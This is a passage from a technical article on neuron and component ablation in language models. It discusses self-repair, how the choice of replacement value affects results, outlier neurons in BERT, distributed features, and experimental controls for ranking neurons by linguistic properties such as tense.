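Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers it was smaller. In the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. The network did not learn to compensate from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, because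 it was trained without dropout.

Those figures concern whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved after ablation.

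Part of the repair comes from normalization. Before scoring the vocabulary, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the score is

(S / S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S / S′) × (change in direct effect).

If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S / S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after they limited the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating it as a rough indication.

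Another part comes from units in feed-forward layers that normally oppose the head. If a head adds x to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3x. Whether this is an underestimate is debatable, because 0.3x was the head's net contribution in the intact model. It is too low only as a measure of what the head contributes before later units respond. With a true backup, by contrast, the intact model gets the full contribution from the ablated component.

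A few units can do much of the repairing. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward layers have 11,008 units each, the top repairing unit offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. However, the units that do the repairing differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten strongest repairers for more than 16% of tokens, so an experimenter could not pick a fixed set of backup units to zero along with the head.

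Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, on a scale from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for opposite ones. If the two contributions are equally long, −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern.

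Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that do not fit. If they are right, a probe might find information in a layer just before the next layer removes it. That would be a real case of a model not using information it encodes, although they did not test any linguistic property.

None of these studies ablated neurons ranked for a linguistic property, so the 70% figure cannot be used to correct the results of the neuron experiments. It does show that a small change in the output is weak evidence that the model does not use what was ablated, particularly when many later layers can adjust to the ablation.

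### What to put in a neuron's place

Zeroing can also exaggerate a neuron's role. Zero represents "no information" only if it is a typical value for the neuron. Suppose neuron d is 10.1 in the past tense and 9.9 in the present, and the model gives "slept" a score of 2a + (d − 10). In a past-tense sentence, replacing d has these effects:

| New value of d | Score for "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
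|---|---|---|
| 10.1 (unchanged) | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| 10, its mean | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 9.9, from a present-tense sentence | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 0 | −8.0 | 0.0003 |

Neuron d normally shifts the score by only 0.1, while neuron a shifts it by 2. But a probe can read tense perfectly from d, so a ranking could place d near the top. Zeroing d would then turn every "slept" into "sleeps", which would seem to confirm that the model relies on d. Checking that only the word's tense changed would not expose the error. The mean-shift edit can have the same problem when it pushes neurons far beyond their usual values.

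Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two possible effects of a replacement value. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Zeroing d deletes almost no information, and nearly all of the damage comes from spoofing.

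Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage. Let A(x) be the component's normal value on input x, M(x) the model's normal output, and M(x, a) its output with the component set to a. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where L is a loss that measures how far the output has moved from the original, and E is the average over inputs X. There is no formula for a*, so they find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

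Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation all replace a component's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, so each removes all the information the component carries about the input. Li and Janson argue that if zero, mean or resampled ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation, which resembles Finlayson and colleagues' swaps, takes the replacement from a closely matched input, so it can leave some of the information in place.

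They compared the methods on attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". The third column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of each method's loss, for the median component:

| Method | Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
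|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | E[A(X)] | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | A(X′), with X′ a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | a* | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), with π(x) a matched input | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing caused nine times as much loss as optimal ablation, and mean ablation caused three times as much. Zeroing also produced the importance ranking least similar to that from counterfactual ablation, so it can affect the order of the components as well as the size of their effects.

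Optimal ablation can also give the wrong answer when the test sentences are unbalanced. If 90% of the subjects are singular, the best constant for a neuron that encodes grammatical number may be close to its singular value. The model would then still choose the right verb in most sentences, and the neuron would look unnecessary. Using equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would prevent this.

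The ranking of the methods changes in a comparison on individual neurons by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. A neuron here is one of the values inside an attention layer before its output matrix. They ablated random neurons in three language models and an image classifier, using zero, mean and resampled values and a method of their own called peak ablation. Peak ablation divides a neuron's observed values into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the language models predicted this share of tokens correctly:

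| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resampled (three versions) | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% |

Zeroing does almost as well as using the mean because most of these neurons have values centred on zero. Resampling was better than zeroing in Li and Janson's test but is much worse here. One likely reason is that Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the values of half the attention neurons at once with values from other inputs, which gives the model a lot of false information. Those inputs were also random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. With 90% of the neurons ablated, no method was best in every model, and in RoBERTa zeroing preserved more accuracy than peak ablation (11.2% against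 6.4%).

The right replacement value depends on the neuron and on how many others change with it. In a ranking experiment, it would be sensible to look at the distribution of each top-ranked neuron's activations before choosing one.

### Outlier neurons

A few neurons in BERT-style models have such extreme values that removing them damages almost everything. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found them through the weights of LayerNorm, the normalization step at the end of each layer. LayerNorm multiplies every neuron by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. An outlier is a neuron for which both weights are usually at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. (They relaxed the criteria for two models.)

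To disable an outlier, they set both weights to zero in every layer, which fixes the neuron at zero throughout the network. They then measured the loss on hidden words, where lower is better:

| Model | Outliers | Intact | Random neurons disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

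Removing two specific neurons raised RoBERTa's perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600, while removing two random ones made almost no difference.

An outlier can easily be mistaken for a grammar neuron if researchers test only a grammar task. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks and then disabled its outliers, neurons 308 and 381. On judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, disabling neuron 381 lowered the score by 22.2 points and disabling neuron 308 lowered it by 2.2. But disabling neuron 381 also lowered the scores on logical inference by 13.7 points and on recognising duplicate questions by 10.8. When the researchers disabled both outliers before fine-tuning, the model lost at most 2.9 points on any task, so the remaining neurons can support these tasks if training lets them adapt.

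*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) replicated the effect in BERT and RoBERTa and linked it to how often tokens occur in the training data. Many linguistic labels correlate with word frequency. For example, function words are much more common than most nouns. An outlier could therefore rank highly for part of speech because it reflects frequency, and zeroing it would badly damage the model's performance for reasons unrelated to part of speech.

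Disabling an outlier in every layer is more drastic than zeroing it in one. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 neurons at a time from either end of their rankings in layer 2 of multilingual BERT without increasing errors. The two ends together cover the whole layer, so each outlier was zeroed in at least one of these tests. Later layers may restore the missing value, since each LayerNorm adds its bias again.

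### When the neuron is the wrong unit

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Zeroing such a neuron to test one function also disrupts the others.

A property can also lie along a direction that combines many neurons, without any neuron being devoted to it. Let t be +1 for past and −1 for present, and let n be +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Suppose two neurons hold

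h₁ = t + n and h₂ = t − n.

The model can recover tense exactly as (h₁ + h₂) / 2 and number exactly as (h₁ − h₂) / 2. After h₁ is zeroed, the formula for tense gives (t − n) / 2, which is 0 for a past-tense singular verb and 1 for a past-tense plural one. The model loses both tense and number for half its verbs. Subtracting the two neurons' average from each of them instead leaves n and −n, which removes tense completely and preserves number. This edit cannot be found by ranking single neurons, because both neurons carry both properties.

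*Amnesic Probing* removes directions of this kind from BERT. Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, and repeat until a new probe does little better than guessing the most common label. Removing broad part-of-speech categories took 264 directions from the final 768-dimensional representation and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing detailed part-of-speech tags took 585 directions and lowered accuracy to 12.3%, but removing 585 random directions also lowered it to 56.5%, so much of the damage came from the size of the edit. Removing information about where phrases begin or where they end did not lower accuracy, although a probe could identify these boundaries with over 83% accuracy. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word being predicted, removing the same two properties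 lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT may still have used information stored in another form.

The features of a sparse autoencoder, few of which are active at once, are a finer unit to ablate. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* ablated features for properties such as tense and number in Llama-3-8B and lowered the average accuracy of probes to 61%, but probe accuracy doesn't measure the model's own predictions. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested the model's preferences. In six models, they zeroed the features that were most active on ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP, which covers 13 broad kinds of grammatical phenomena. A true error detector should meet three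 conditions: zeroing it makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, doesn't change the probability of grammatical ones, and affects the ungrammatical ones more. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, met all three with the required statistical tests. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, zeroing raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so most of the effect was unrelated to agreement. The third condition is stricter than its description, because their formula requires the ablated model to prefer the ungrammatical sentence on average. A feature would therefore fail if zeroing it only weakened the preference for the grammatical sentence.

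Sparse features can be redundant too. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single vocabulary item. This lowered the item's score in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the item stayed within a factor of two of its original rank in 96–98% of cases. Deleting features from other autoencoders trained on the same model had stronger effects, so whether a feature appears necessary depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the representation.

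### Controls for each kind of error

Random and reversed rankings are the basic controls, but one random set is not enough when a layer contains outliers. With three outliers among 768 neurons, a random set of 50 has an 18% chance of including at least one, so removing most sets would look harmless and removing a few might be very damaging. Researchers should draw many sets and report the full range of results, with and without the outliers.

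The random neurons should also resemble the selected ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each set of ablated features with other features that are active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy more than ablating the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. Those tasks did not concern grammar, but the same approach would work for neurons matched by layer, average value and variance.

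When several neurons encode the same information, they need to be zeroed together. Testing every pair in a layer of 768 neurons would take 294,528 ablations, so a practical test zeroes a growing set of neurons in ranked order, along with close copies that the ranking may have placed further down. If a retrained probe can still predict tense from the remaining neurons, an unchanged output does not show that the model makes no use of tense. Joint ablation also cannot show whether the intact model used a backup component, because zeroing a component and its backup together changes the output even if the backup was idle before.

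To avoid abnormal inputs, researchers can replace a neuron's value with its mean or with its value from a matched sentence, such as the same sentence in another tense. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the normalization factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation. In one head of Pythia-160M, zeroing reduced this factor on every token they examined, while resampling reduced it on 91% of tokens. Even normal values can form an abnormal combination, so the number of neurons changed at once still matters.

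Finally, the measure should compare "slept" with "sleeps", as the agreement tests do with verb forms, and record the ratio of their probabilities as well as the model's choice. The ablation should also leave other contrasts unchanged. If zeroing the top neurons for tense weakens the preference for "she sleeps" over "she sleep" as much as the preference for "slept" over "sleeps", the experiment has not isolated tense.
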